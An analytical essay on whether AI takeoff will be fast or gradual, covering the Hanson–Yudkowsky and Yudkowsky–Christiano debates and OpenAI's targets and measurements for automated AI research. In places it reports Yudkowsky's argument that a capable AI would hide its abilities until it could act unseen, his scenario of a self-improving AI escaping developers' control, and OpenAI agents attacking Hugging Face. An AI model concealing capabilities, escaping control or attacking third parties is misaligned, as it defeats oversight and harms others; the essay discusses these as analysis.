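# Did AI Companies' Targets for Automated AI Researchers Vindicate Fast-Takeoff Thinkers?

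## The dispute over how fast AI would take off

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who expect one have argued for years about how long it will last. Some expect a fast takeoff, which would take hours to months and give little warning. Others expect a continuous takeoff, in which weaker AI systems would transform the world over years before the strongest ones arrive.

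In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set target dates for two systems. The first was an automated research intern, due by September 2026, that would do well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. The second was an automated AI researcher, due by March 2028, that could complete larger AI research projects on its own. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had the intern.

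Both targets are for machines that do AI research, a step that theories of fast takeoff have relied on since the 1960s. The best-known defender of continuous takeoff also expected AI to do AI research, so the targets don't show that the companies now accept fast takeoff, and the two camps must disagree about something else.

### What "fast" and "slow" mean

Writers also call a fast takeoff a hard takeoff, or "foom", and they call a continuous takeoff slow or soft. They use "slow" for different lengths of time, however. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions AI Impacts quotes, reserved it for a takeoff of decades or centuries. He called a takeoff of months or years moderate, and one of minutes to days fast. A takeoff that lasts a few years, which its defenders usually call slow, would be moderate on his scale.

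A gradual takeoff could also be frightening to live through. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compared it to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but which nobody would want to ski down. He was discussing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Davidson expected clearly superhuman systems within another year, so the whole change would take about four years at most, or roughly one term of a government.

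The terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence also recur throughout the literature. AGI is AI that can do roughly the range of intellectual work that people can, and superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans across that range.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the central idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided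 it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*. That forecast was wrong, but the argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on the date.

Researchers now call the process Good described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. An intelligence explosion is the runaway rise in ability that this process might produce. Some economists use the phrase only for growth that would reach infinity in finite time.

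Good's reasoning is not enough to estimate the speed of a takeoff, which also depends on the returns to research and the generation time. The returns to research are how much further progress a given improvement in AI produces, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If returns are high enough, AI progress undergoes self-sustaining acceleration, meaning it keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, compute (the computing power that developers use to train and run AI) or any other outside input. The generation time is how long one round of AI improving AI takes. Even with high returns, the takeoff would be long if each round took a year.

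The 1965 argument has a second gap. Good began with a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything, so he did not need to consider the period when machines can do a third or a half of a research team's work. Most of the later dispute is about that period.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated how fast AI would take off in a long series of blog posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

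Yudkowsky gave his clearest statement of the claim near the end, in *What I think if not why*. He thought a fast, local jump in capability was likely at some point in the development of AI. By "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". By "foom" he meant that one system would become far smarter than anything else around and able to quickly deliver technologies that would take people decades. "Local" means that the jump happens inside a single project while the rest of the world stays roughly where it was.

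Yudkowsky expected such speed because, as he argued in *Hard takeoff*, feedback amplifies small differences. When a system's improvements help it make further improvements, slightly poor returns cause the process to peter out and slightly good returns cause it to run away. A takeoff that people could comfortably follow would require returns to diminish in exactly the right way, which he thought unlikely. He called this narrow possibility the soft takeoff "keyhole". Readers objected at the time that someone who cannot make quantitative predictions cannot justify allowing a takeoff of an hour or a day while excluding one of six months. That objection still has force, although another reader answered that a lower bound on the growth curve might be enough. Without such a bound, the keyhole argument casts doubt on every particular pace, including hours.

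Hanson based his case on how tools have improved in the past. Some tools help people improve other tools, sometimes in a loop where A improves B, B improves C, and C improves A. He imagined a company called UberTool that plans to put a set of such tools through a burst of mutual improvement, keep the results to itself, and lower its costs enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Hanson argued that such bursts do happen but usually run out quickly, and by his count no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

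The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone which tools would matter, and his skilled team used its own inventions to make more. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool requires both a few key ideas and "thousands of small insights", which accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why this would not also apply to a single AI mind or a small team of them.

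He added that winners find it hard to keep their knowledge from rivals. Farming and industry produced much less inequality between competitors than the origin of life did, in his view mainly because information leaked more easily and rivals could copy it. Yudkowsky proposed another factor, "recursivity", which is the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round. He thought recursivity and compounding early wins together explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson answered that he could not see AIs having more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

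Engelbart's inventions changed how his researchers worked but not their brains. An AI that redesigns AI changes the researcher itself, so Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence about such an AI than Hanson suggested. But Yudkowsky had no closer historical example to cite.

### Christiano's test

Hanson expected the first human-like AIs to be uploaded human brains, an idea that lost support as machine learning advanced. Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes how Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over the gradualist case. Christiano restated it in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) and gave slow takeoff a testable definition. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval, and an eight-year doubling likewise comes before a two-year doubling.

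World output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. Christiano's "slow" takeoff thus includes several years of growth at nearly seven times the present rate before the phase he would call fast. He chose the threshold to be faster than any historical precedent. AI Impacts then checked estimates of past world output and found two doublings, around the time of the agricultural revolution, that had happened without the slower doubling first. Christiano accepted the correction, though he doubted the numbers.

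Christiano's basic argument is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an impact, so weaker AI will have changed the world radically by the time powerful AGI arrives. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to this pattern. He thought the whole disagreement was about what happens before powerful AGI. Financial incentives strengthen his argument. If a company can raise some sum to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits.

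Christiano's essay also addresses recursive self-improvement, which looks like the obvious objection. He granted most of what Good had claimed, writing that people can use powerful AI to develop better AI and that this will lead to "runaway growth", but he denied that it implies a sudden jump. He argued that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it, and that AI will accelerate AI development slightly, then significantly, before it does so radically. On this view, AI research by AI is one more step in a growth process whose rate has been rising through most of history. In the short version he posted alongside the essay, he wrote that the "crappier AGI" will also improve itself, only more slowly.

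OpenAI aims to build an AI that does a research intern's work under supervision before it builds one that runs projects alone, which is close to what Christiano described in this passage.

### The exchange of 2021

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky worked through Christiano's essay point by point in a chat room, and the two then argued live. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky did not accept world output as the measure of takeoff speed. He expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He argued that regulators would keep useful AI out of much of the economy until then, since governments can hold up a self-driving car or a vaccine for years after the technology works. He also argued that a sufficiently capable AI would have reason to conceal its abilities, and that if it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, it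 would wait until it could hide everything before acting. Growth figures could therefore look ordinary until the end, whatever was happening inside the laboratories.

He also rejected the inference that similar technologies have similar impact. Nobody had published a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to existing AI methods but still broke the trend in Go. He said that after any fast takeoff, people could look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the final one. An hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, it was slightly short of doing so.

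Both men kept returning to the example of the chimpanzee. Human brains are a modest modification of an ape's, yet chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano considered this the best argument for fast takeoff but thought it weak. He argued that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful and will pick up such improvements as soon as they can. Yudkowsky granted that this should change the curve of AI progress somewhat. He still held that the human case shows something about intelligence itself: a small addition to a brain can yield ability across a huge range of new subjects, and AI developers may come across an addition of that kind.

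Yudkowsky wanted the discussion to rest on estimated returns instead of analogies, as in his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. *New report*, the post that introduced the paper, lists topics including what can be learned from fossils about returns on brain size, and how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from individual intelligence rather than accumulated knowledge. Alexander thought Christiano had the stronger case in the chimpanzee argument. He also found it odd that Yudkowsky used this analogy so often while committed to avoiding analogies.

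Yudkowsky's reply on self-improvement was also an analogy, from nuclear physics. In a chain reaction, the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with a multiplication factor of 0.999 shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while one at 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. Similarly, a smooth rise in AI's ability to improve AI could produce an abrupt change in results. Yudkowsky guessed that the mediocre stage would last a month, or possibly an hour. He complained that Christiano tacitly took "before" to mean "5 years before" when it might mean "5 days before".

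The analogy supports less than Yudkowsky drew from it. At a multiplication factor of 1.001, a quantity needs about 693 generations to double, which takes 29 days if a generation lasts an hour and almost 58 years if it lasts a month. Crossing the threshold makes growth possible, but its speed depends on the generation time, which the analogy doesn't specify. Yudkowsky had addressed speed elsewhere, in an argument about Moore's law, the long-running trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every year and a half. That trend held for engineers who think at human speed. He argued that minds running a million times faster would do a year and a half of thinking in about 47 seconds, so it would be strange if the doubling still took as long. Alexander, who reports the argument, notes that at such speeds other inputs would hold the work back. How much depends on chips, experiments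 and factories, and neither man had figures for it in 2021.

In Alexander's reconstruction of the dispute, Christiano treats AI research as work that people and machines do together, with the human share falling gradually towards zero. To reject this, Yudkowsky has to hold either that no AI can do two thirds of groundbreaking research, because one that could do that much could do all of it, or that AI passes through the partial stages in hours or days. Alexander found both implausible. Against the idea that research ability comes all at once, he pointed to laboratories where interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor to solve some of the problems. OpenAI later used the word "intern" for its first target.

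Yudkowsky's own illustration of a fast takeoff complicates this, because it begins with an AI acting as a junior research assistant. He imagined an AI working on a dozen experiments inside DeepMind, "tentatively helping to build smaller AIs". Its successor then starts working on itself, the developers add ten times the computing power, and the result escapes their control. He stressed that this was only one possible path.

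The live conversation settled little. The two agreed to look for predictions on which they differed but had trouble finding any, because steady growth looks the same until the end whether or not sudden death follows it. Some months later they agreed on one bet, about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Neither was certain the other was wrong. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at about 30%, and the chance of something like Yudkowsky's more extreme world at 10 to 20%. Christiano also said that the more impact weak AI systems had, the more the evidence would favor his view, since he expected them to have a great deal of impact and Yudkowsky expected very little.

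### Four questions inside one

The question of whether takeoff would be fast or slow combines four questions that can have different answers. For example, *Lossy self-improvement*, in the newsletter Interconnects, accepts self-improvement but rejects fast takeoff. The table lists the positions of Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano, and shows where a laboratory meeting or missing its target could count as evidence. Hanson's view of the pace is taken from Alexander's summary.

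| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Christiano | Could a lab's target confirm or refute an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will people use AI to improve AI? | Yes | Yes, as tools have long helped to make tools | Yes, and it leads to runaway growth | Yes, but all three gave the same answer |
| How smooth is progress before AI research is fully automated? | Perhaps a month, or an hour, between mediocre and great | Smooth: many small insights from many people | Smooth: weaker systems transform the world first | Partly, through the stages and the time between them |
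| How fast is progress afterwards? | Weeks or hours | Decades, with no single turning point | Very fast in the end, after a four-year doubling | No |
| Does one project pull far ahead? | Yes | Unlikely, because know-how leaks | Unlikely, because the world has already changed around it | No, not without a comparison with rivals |

If a laboratory meets a target for automated research, that confirms that AI can help improve AI. Good, Yudkowsky and Christiano all said it would, so the result counts only against people who doubted all three.

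The targets are most relevant to how smooth progress is before full automation. OpenAI's dates put eighteen months between the intern and the researcher, which is far longer than five days and well short of five years. If the intern proves useful and remains an intern for a year or more, the idea that AI passes through the partial stages in hours or days will have been wrong about at least one stage. If full automation follows the intern within weeks, Christiano will have been wrong. One way to track progress between announcements is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In a continuous takeoff, the time horizon would lengthen steadily. Yudkowsky could accept the same curve, since he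 always allowed for smooth trends underneath an abrupt change in the world.

The targets do not indicate how fast progress would be after full automation, because that period begins only once the automated researcher exists. OpenAI could deliver one on schedule in March 2028, and research could then speed up a little or enormously. The targets also do not indicate whether one project would pull far ahead. OpenAI's schedule covers only OpenAI, and judging whether it was breaking away from its competitors would require knowing how far behind they were and whether the gap widened once machines took over the research.

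## What the developers promised, and what a promise can show

OpenAI announced its two dates in a livestream on 28 October 2025, and its leaders hedged them from the start. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. In a post on X the next day, which timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces, he described the dates as internal goals and wrote that "we may totally fail at this goal". He published them anyway because he thought that, given the possible impact, openness was in the public interest. The intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI.

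Some press coverage was more definite than Altman's own statements. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, wrote that OpenAI was "tracking toward" both systems, and The Information called the dates a "very specific prediction". But Altman gave no probability for either date. A chief executive can call an outcome plausible when he gives it a one-in-three chance, and a company can set a goal that it expects to miss. Because the goals are internal, OpenAI can meet them without releasing anything, so outsiders depend on the company's own account of whether it has succeeded.

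Altman also offered the 2028 target in place of an answer about AGI. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that, when asked when AGI would arrive, he said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that AGI would be a "process over a number of years". He would rather aim for an automated researcher by March 2028, and define what that meant, than look for a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone. A date for a particular kind of system should be easier to check than a date for AGI, but only once someone has defined the system, and Altman left that to OpenAI. His answer is also closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's, because the continuous camp expects a process that takes a number of years.

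Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the two stages. The near-term aim was to show that the intern could handle packages of work from end to end and reliably propose follow-up experiments, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The 2028 system would take on larger research projects, forming hypotheses, running the experiments and writing up the results with limited human supervision.

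Pachocki also said that superintelligence might be less than a decade away. This bears more directly on takeoff than anything else in the livestream, but it is consistent with almost any view of how fast takeoff will be. Less than a decade from October 2025 means before October 2035, about seven and a half years after the automated researcher is due. A takeoff lasting one week in the spring of 2028 would fit, and so would one lasting seven years.

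On the same day, OpenAI completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A non-profit foundation governs the new company and started with a stake of about 26%. Bellan noted that the change freed OpenAI from limits in its non-profit charter and gave it new ways to raise capital. OpenAI planned about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity at a total cost of about $1.4 trillion, or some $47 billion per gigawatt, and Altman eventually wanted to add a gigawatt every week. Investors therefore learned of the automated researcher, the cost of the computing capacity and the new corporate structure at about the same time. The timing doesn't show that the targets were insincere, since a company that fully believed in them would need the money too.

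### How the wording changed

Altman had said that OpenAI would define what an automated researcher was, so the company's later wording matters. In March 2026 Pachocki gave an interview to MIT Technology Review. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that the company was refocusing its research on this one goal, a fully automated system of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks through actions such as running code. Hvylya, a news site that summarised the interview, quotes Pachocki describing the intern as a system to which people could delegate tasks that would take a person "a few days". The 2028 system would work on problems too large or complex for humans alone. This is bolder than the livestream's description, in which the researcher's projects were only "larger" than the intern's.

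A podcast host asked Pachocki that spring how OpenAI would know when it had reached the intern stage. According to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he replied that he separated the intern from the full researcher by how long a system could work on its own and how specific its instructions had to be. Both are matters of degree, so a system could improve on them gradually, as Christiano would expect, or suddenly, as Yudkowsky would. The time horizon measures something close to the first, but Pachocki gave no figure for either that would mark the boundary between the intern and the full researcher.

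OpenAI published its current definition in September 2026, when it announced that it had met the intern goal. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an intern is a system that does "well-defined research tasks" while a person directs it, and at least some of those tasks would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. This is stricter than the March wording in one way, because a task that takes a skilled researcher three days is usually harder than one that takes just anybody three days. It is looser in other ways, because the tasks have to be well defined, a person has to direct the work, and the intern doesn't have to propose follow-up experiments. The change may be smaller than it looks, since the follow-up requirement comes from a press account of the livestream and OpenAI may never have treated it as part of the goal.

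The definition also gives no success rate. A system that finishes one in ten of its three-day tasks can in some sense carry out such tasks, as can one that finishes nine in ten, but only the second would change how a laboratory works.

OpenAI's description of the 2028 system became more modest too. In September it said it aimed to build an automated AI researcher that could "work under human supervision" on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Fortune (2026) took this to mean a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Altman and Pachocki retreated more explicitly in a joint post. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that they wrote of a "tandem" between humans and machines, whereas OpenAI had previously described a fully autonomous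 system. They kept the March 2028 date but presented it as an "internal belief" about what "may" happen by then. They also called for an international body that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary.

Takeoff speed depends heavily on whether machines automate research fully or work in tandem with people. Suppose human decisions take up a tenth of a research project's time, and machines come to do everything else instantly. The project would run ten times faster, but better machines could not speed it up further unless people gave up some of those decisions. Good's argument had no such limit, because his machine designed its successors without waiting for anyone. People and machines working in tandem could still speed up research enormously, but OpenAI's 2028 target now describes something further from Good's machine than it did in October 2025.

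OpenAI does not appear to have moved the date. Its second progress report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), cautions that the company's reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI".

### Why OpenAI wants an automated researcher

That caution is hard to reconcile with what Pachocki had written two months earlier, on the day OpenAI announced the intern. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the company focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He also wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but doesn't prioritize this because work on self-improvement and on automating alignment research is more urgent.

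Pachocki denied that his words implied that speeding up AI research was a good idea for the world, especially in the short term. He thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared a safety standard. OpenAI took a similar position in September. It listed several benefits of automated research, such as cheaper AI and better defences against dangerous systems, but wrote that these did not make rapid self-improvement "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". The two September statements and the November one can be reconciled if "full RSI" means a process that runs without people. OpenAI would then be pursuing self-improvement up to some point short of that, without having said where the point lies.

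Pachocki's essay gives no date for the automated researcher, but its theory of AI progress bears on how fast a takeoff would be. He thinks growing computing power drives progress, and he sees most new algorithms as discoveries made along the way. He calls automated AI research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". If he is right, a million automated researchers would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas on, and the takeoff would be slower than the speed of their thinking suggests. But he expects AI to improve the hardware as well. He also has a "strong expectation" that AI can keep up its recent speed of progress until it reaches recursive self-improvement, and he thinks the next few years will probably bring jumps in ability at least as large as those since 2023. However, he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit progress. Fast-takeoff thinkers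 could cite the passage about jumps, and gradualists could cite the passages about compute and monitoring.

In June 2025, before OpenAI had set any dates, Altman described existing AI tools as a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*. By that description, self-improvement had already begun in a weak form, with people still doing most of the work, as Christiano had expected.

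In *The Gentle Singularity; the Fast Takeoff*, a commentator guesses where the dates came from. September 2026 is eighteen months after March 2025, and March 2028 is another eighteen months after that. OpenAI released its first coding agent in the spring of 2025, and in April of that year it added self-improvement to the dangerous capabilities it tracks. The commentator infers that OpenAI began a three-year project that March and put a milestone halfway through. The evidence is circumstantial, but if the inference is correct, the dates came from OpenAI's planning calendar, not from extending a measured trend to the level of a researcher.

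The Information described an AI that does research to improve itself as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI, and its reporter was struck by how specific the livestream's dates were. A company that sets a target also commits staff and computers to it, which someone who works at a company doesn't do by making a forecast. In May 2026, for example, Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gave odds for an AI that builds its own successor. His forecast is about the whole field, so it can be right or wrong without Anthropic doing anything.

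### How much a target should change anyone's mind

OpenAI's targets are good evidence that it intends to automate AI research, especially because it moved researchers to the goal and passed over work in mathematics that it thought it could do. The company gave up more by making those choices than by announcing a target. The targets are also some evidence that OpenAI is confident it can meet them, because newspapers would report a missed date.

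But a company might announce such targets even if its leaders privately doubted them. An ambitious goal helps to persuade investors to pay for data centres and to recruit researchers who want to work on the most important project in the field. Altman's warning that OpenAI might totally fail makes missing the date less embarrassing, and OpenAI is less likely to miss it because it controls the definitions. Pachocki's competitive motive applies whatever he thinks about takeoff, since a laboratory that expected ten years of gradual change would still want automated researchers before its rivals had them.

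Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh this. It says that evidence favours one theory over another to the extent that the evidence was more probable under the first theory:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the target if takeoff is fast ÷ probability of the target if the rival view is true)

The table illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. In this example, a leading developer had a 90% chance of announcing a target like OpenAI's if the fast view was right, and the reader began with even odds between that view and one rival.

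| Chance the rival view gave to such a target | Factor by which the odds change | Even odds for the fast view become |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 45% | 2 | 67% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 82% |

For the continuous view, 80% seems about right. Christiano already expected AI to help develop better AI, so he had little reason to be surprised when a company set a date for it. A reader who began undecided should raise the chance of a fast takeoff from 50% to 53%. Christiano, who put that chance at about 30% in 2021, would move to about 33%. An undecided reader would need nineteen independent announcements of this strength to pass 90%, and announcements by competing laboratories are not independent, because each one puts pressure on the other laboratories.

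A fast-takeoff thinker could object that 80% is too generous. Christiano's test requires a four-year doubling of world output to come first. A four-year doubling that ended in March 2028 would have had to begin in March 2024, and growth has stayed at its usual rate. If a developer can plausibly aim for automated researchers while the economy looks ordinary, perhaps that should have had a lower probability under the continuous view, such as 60% or 45%. The objection has some force, but it would have more if OpenAI had built an automated researcher by October 2025 instead of announcing a plan for one. Even if the researcher arrived on time, it could still take years to produce the growth Christiano was talking about.

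The last row of the table covers a different rival, the view that AI would come nowhere near doing research this decade. Someone who held it might have given only a 20% chance that a leading developer would set such a target. Against this rival, the odds shift by 4.5 to 1 in favour of the fast view and by 4 to 1 in favour of the continuous view, which gave the target an 80% chance. Suppose a reader starts with a third of their belief in each of the three views. After the announcement they should have about 47% in fast takeoff, 42% in continuous takeoff and 11% in the sceptical view. Fast takeoff gained only at the sceptical view's expense, and continuous takeoff gained too. People who expected a fast takeoff could miss this if they look only at the rise in their own theory and conclude that events have vindicated them.

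Even the 20% is open to challenge. A sceptic who thinks that AI companies promise whatever will attract money would also have expected such a target, perhaps with a probability of 70%. The target therefore shifts the odds against that sceptic's view by a factor of only about 1.3. OpenAI would have to show results to persuade that sceptic.

None of these calculations covers the speed of progress after March 2028. A forecast about that period could distinguish the two camps much better. If OpenAI had predicted that its automated researcher would produce a year's worth of progress in its first week, that prediction would have been far more probable under the fast view. Its leaders made no such prediction. They came nearest in OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), posted nine days after the livestream. The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice*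 quotes the company's expectation that AI would soon do tasks that take a person days or weeks. OpenAI wrote that it did not know how to think about systems that could do tasks that would take a person centuries.

OpenAI has also said it will slow or stop development if it cannot make its systems safe enough. It paused some training in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If developers slow or pause development in this way after 2028, the takeoff could last for years even if Yudkowsky was right about how fast the technology could advance.

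## What the developers' own measurements show

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had an automated research intern. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that the company had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and announced the result itself. But OpenAI also published a good deal of the data behind its claim, and outsiders have used that data to reach less favourable conclusions.

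OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, so the best evidence that it has built one would be a record of agents finishing tasks of that length. Most of OpenAI's figures instead measure how much its staff use agents, which is easier to count.

### How much work the agents do

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI calculated these sums at the prices it charges outside customers, so they are not what the agents cost the company. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, which is in the range of a salary. OpenAI counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

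The most quoted figure is 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. To get it, OpenAI added up the time its agents spent running, converted the total into eight-hour days, and compared it with the hours its staff worked. Before June 2026 the agents' total was smaller than the staff's, so the ratio more than tripled in about two and a half months.

But running time is a poor measure of accomplishment. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as a full workday, while one that does a person's day of work in ten minutes counts as a forty-eighth of a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly concludes that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace.

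The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose, and in August 2026 it reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI noted that the rise coincided with both the spread of Codex, its coding agent, and significant growth in its supply of compute. Researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents, and OpenAI did not separate the two causes.

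OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a classification from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. It divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating findings. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

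OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. This understates planning, because a program can take thousands of tokens while a decision to abandon a line of research can take one sentence. The small share therefore doesn't prove that agents had little influence on decisions. OpenAI also says that people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or stop, which is better evidence on that point.

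A drop in requests for help from colleagues may be more convincing evidence than the spending on agents. OpenAI's researchers posted fewer new questions during 2026 in the internal channel where they ask other teams for technical support. Attendance also fell at some teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had gone instead. A company can raise its agent spending by telling everyone to use agents, but researchers with a broken experiment have little reason to stop asking their colleagues unless the agents' answers are good enough.

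### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI also measured success directly. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with agents from January to July, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, but in the last six months of the data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

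A task of four to eight hours takes at most one working day, less than the few days in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI also wrote that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so a person has to stay available to direct them. This is consistent with the claim to have an intern, because the definition allows for human direction.

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, used the same data to estimate what length of task the agents can complete on their own. They succeeded without intervention on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimated their 80% time horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, at roughly 15 minutes for the first seven months of 2026. July's results were close to the average for the whole period, so he found no sign of rapid growth.

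That seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that success rates rose. This may be partly because Naam counted only unaided successes, and agents could have become better at finishing work with a person's help without getting better at working alone. Researchers may also have given the agents messier tasks as they came to trust them. If so, the agents would have faced a harder test in July than in January, and a flat line would hide some real improvement.

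OpenAI published a longer series in November, and Google released a similar chart for one period. Naam's follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He no longer described the trend as flat. The horizon grew between June and October, but far more slowly than the usual forecasts implied.

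Those forecasts rely on work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and publishes the best-known chart of time horizons. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people about three hours. Naam used METR's results to estimate time horizons for newer models from their scores on a general index of AI ability. His estimates were 33 times the horizon he found at OpenAI and 41 times the one he found at Google.

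Much of the 33-fold gap may come from how METR times its tasks. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. That would leave a factor of about three. Some of this may be because ordinary research work is messier than a benchmark that a program can score. Naam is right that the benchmark overstates what agents can do alone inside a laboratory, but his figures give less support to the claim that the agents themselves are weak.

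The horizon's growth rate matters more than its current length. If an automated AI researcher had to finish 40-hour tasks unaided 80% of the time, OpenAI's horizon would have to grow 150-fold from 16 minutes, which is a little over seven doublings. Doing that between October 2026 and March 2028 would require a doubling about every ten weeks. OpenAI's actual target is easier, since the researcher will work under human supervision and the company has given no success rate. Still, slow growth in the second half of 2026 would leave a great deal to do by March 2028.

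Unreliable agents can also be useful. Some of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, at most a little under half, needed no intervention. If a researcher can check a result in a minute, it makes sense to start ten attempts and keep the one that works. The value of such agents depends on how easy it is to tell good work from bad, which is often hard in open-ended research.

### Two rejected papers

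Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this kind of work from outside the companies. They took the main research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a table of data has drifted from what a model expects. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for GPUs to produce a publishable paper on each question. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same problems, then graded the results.

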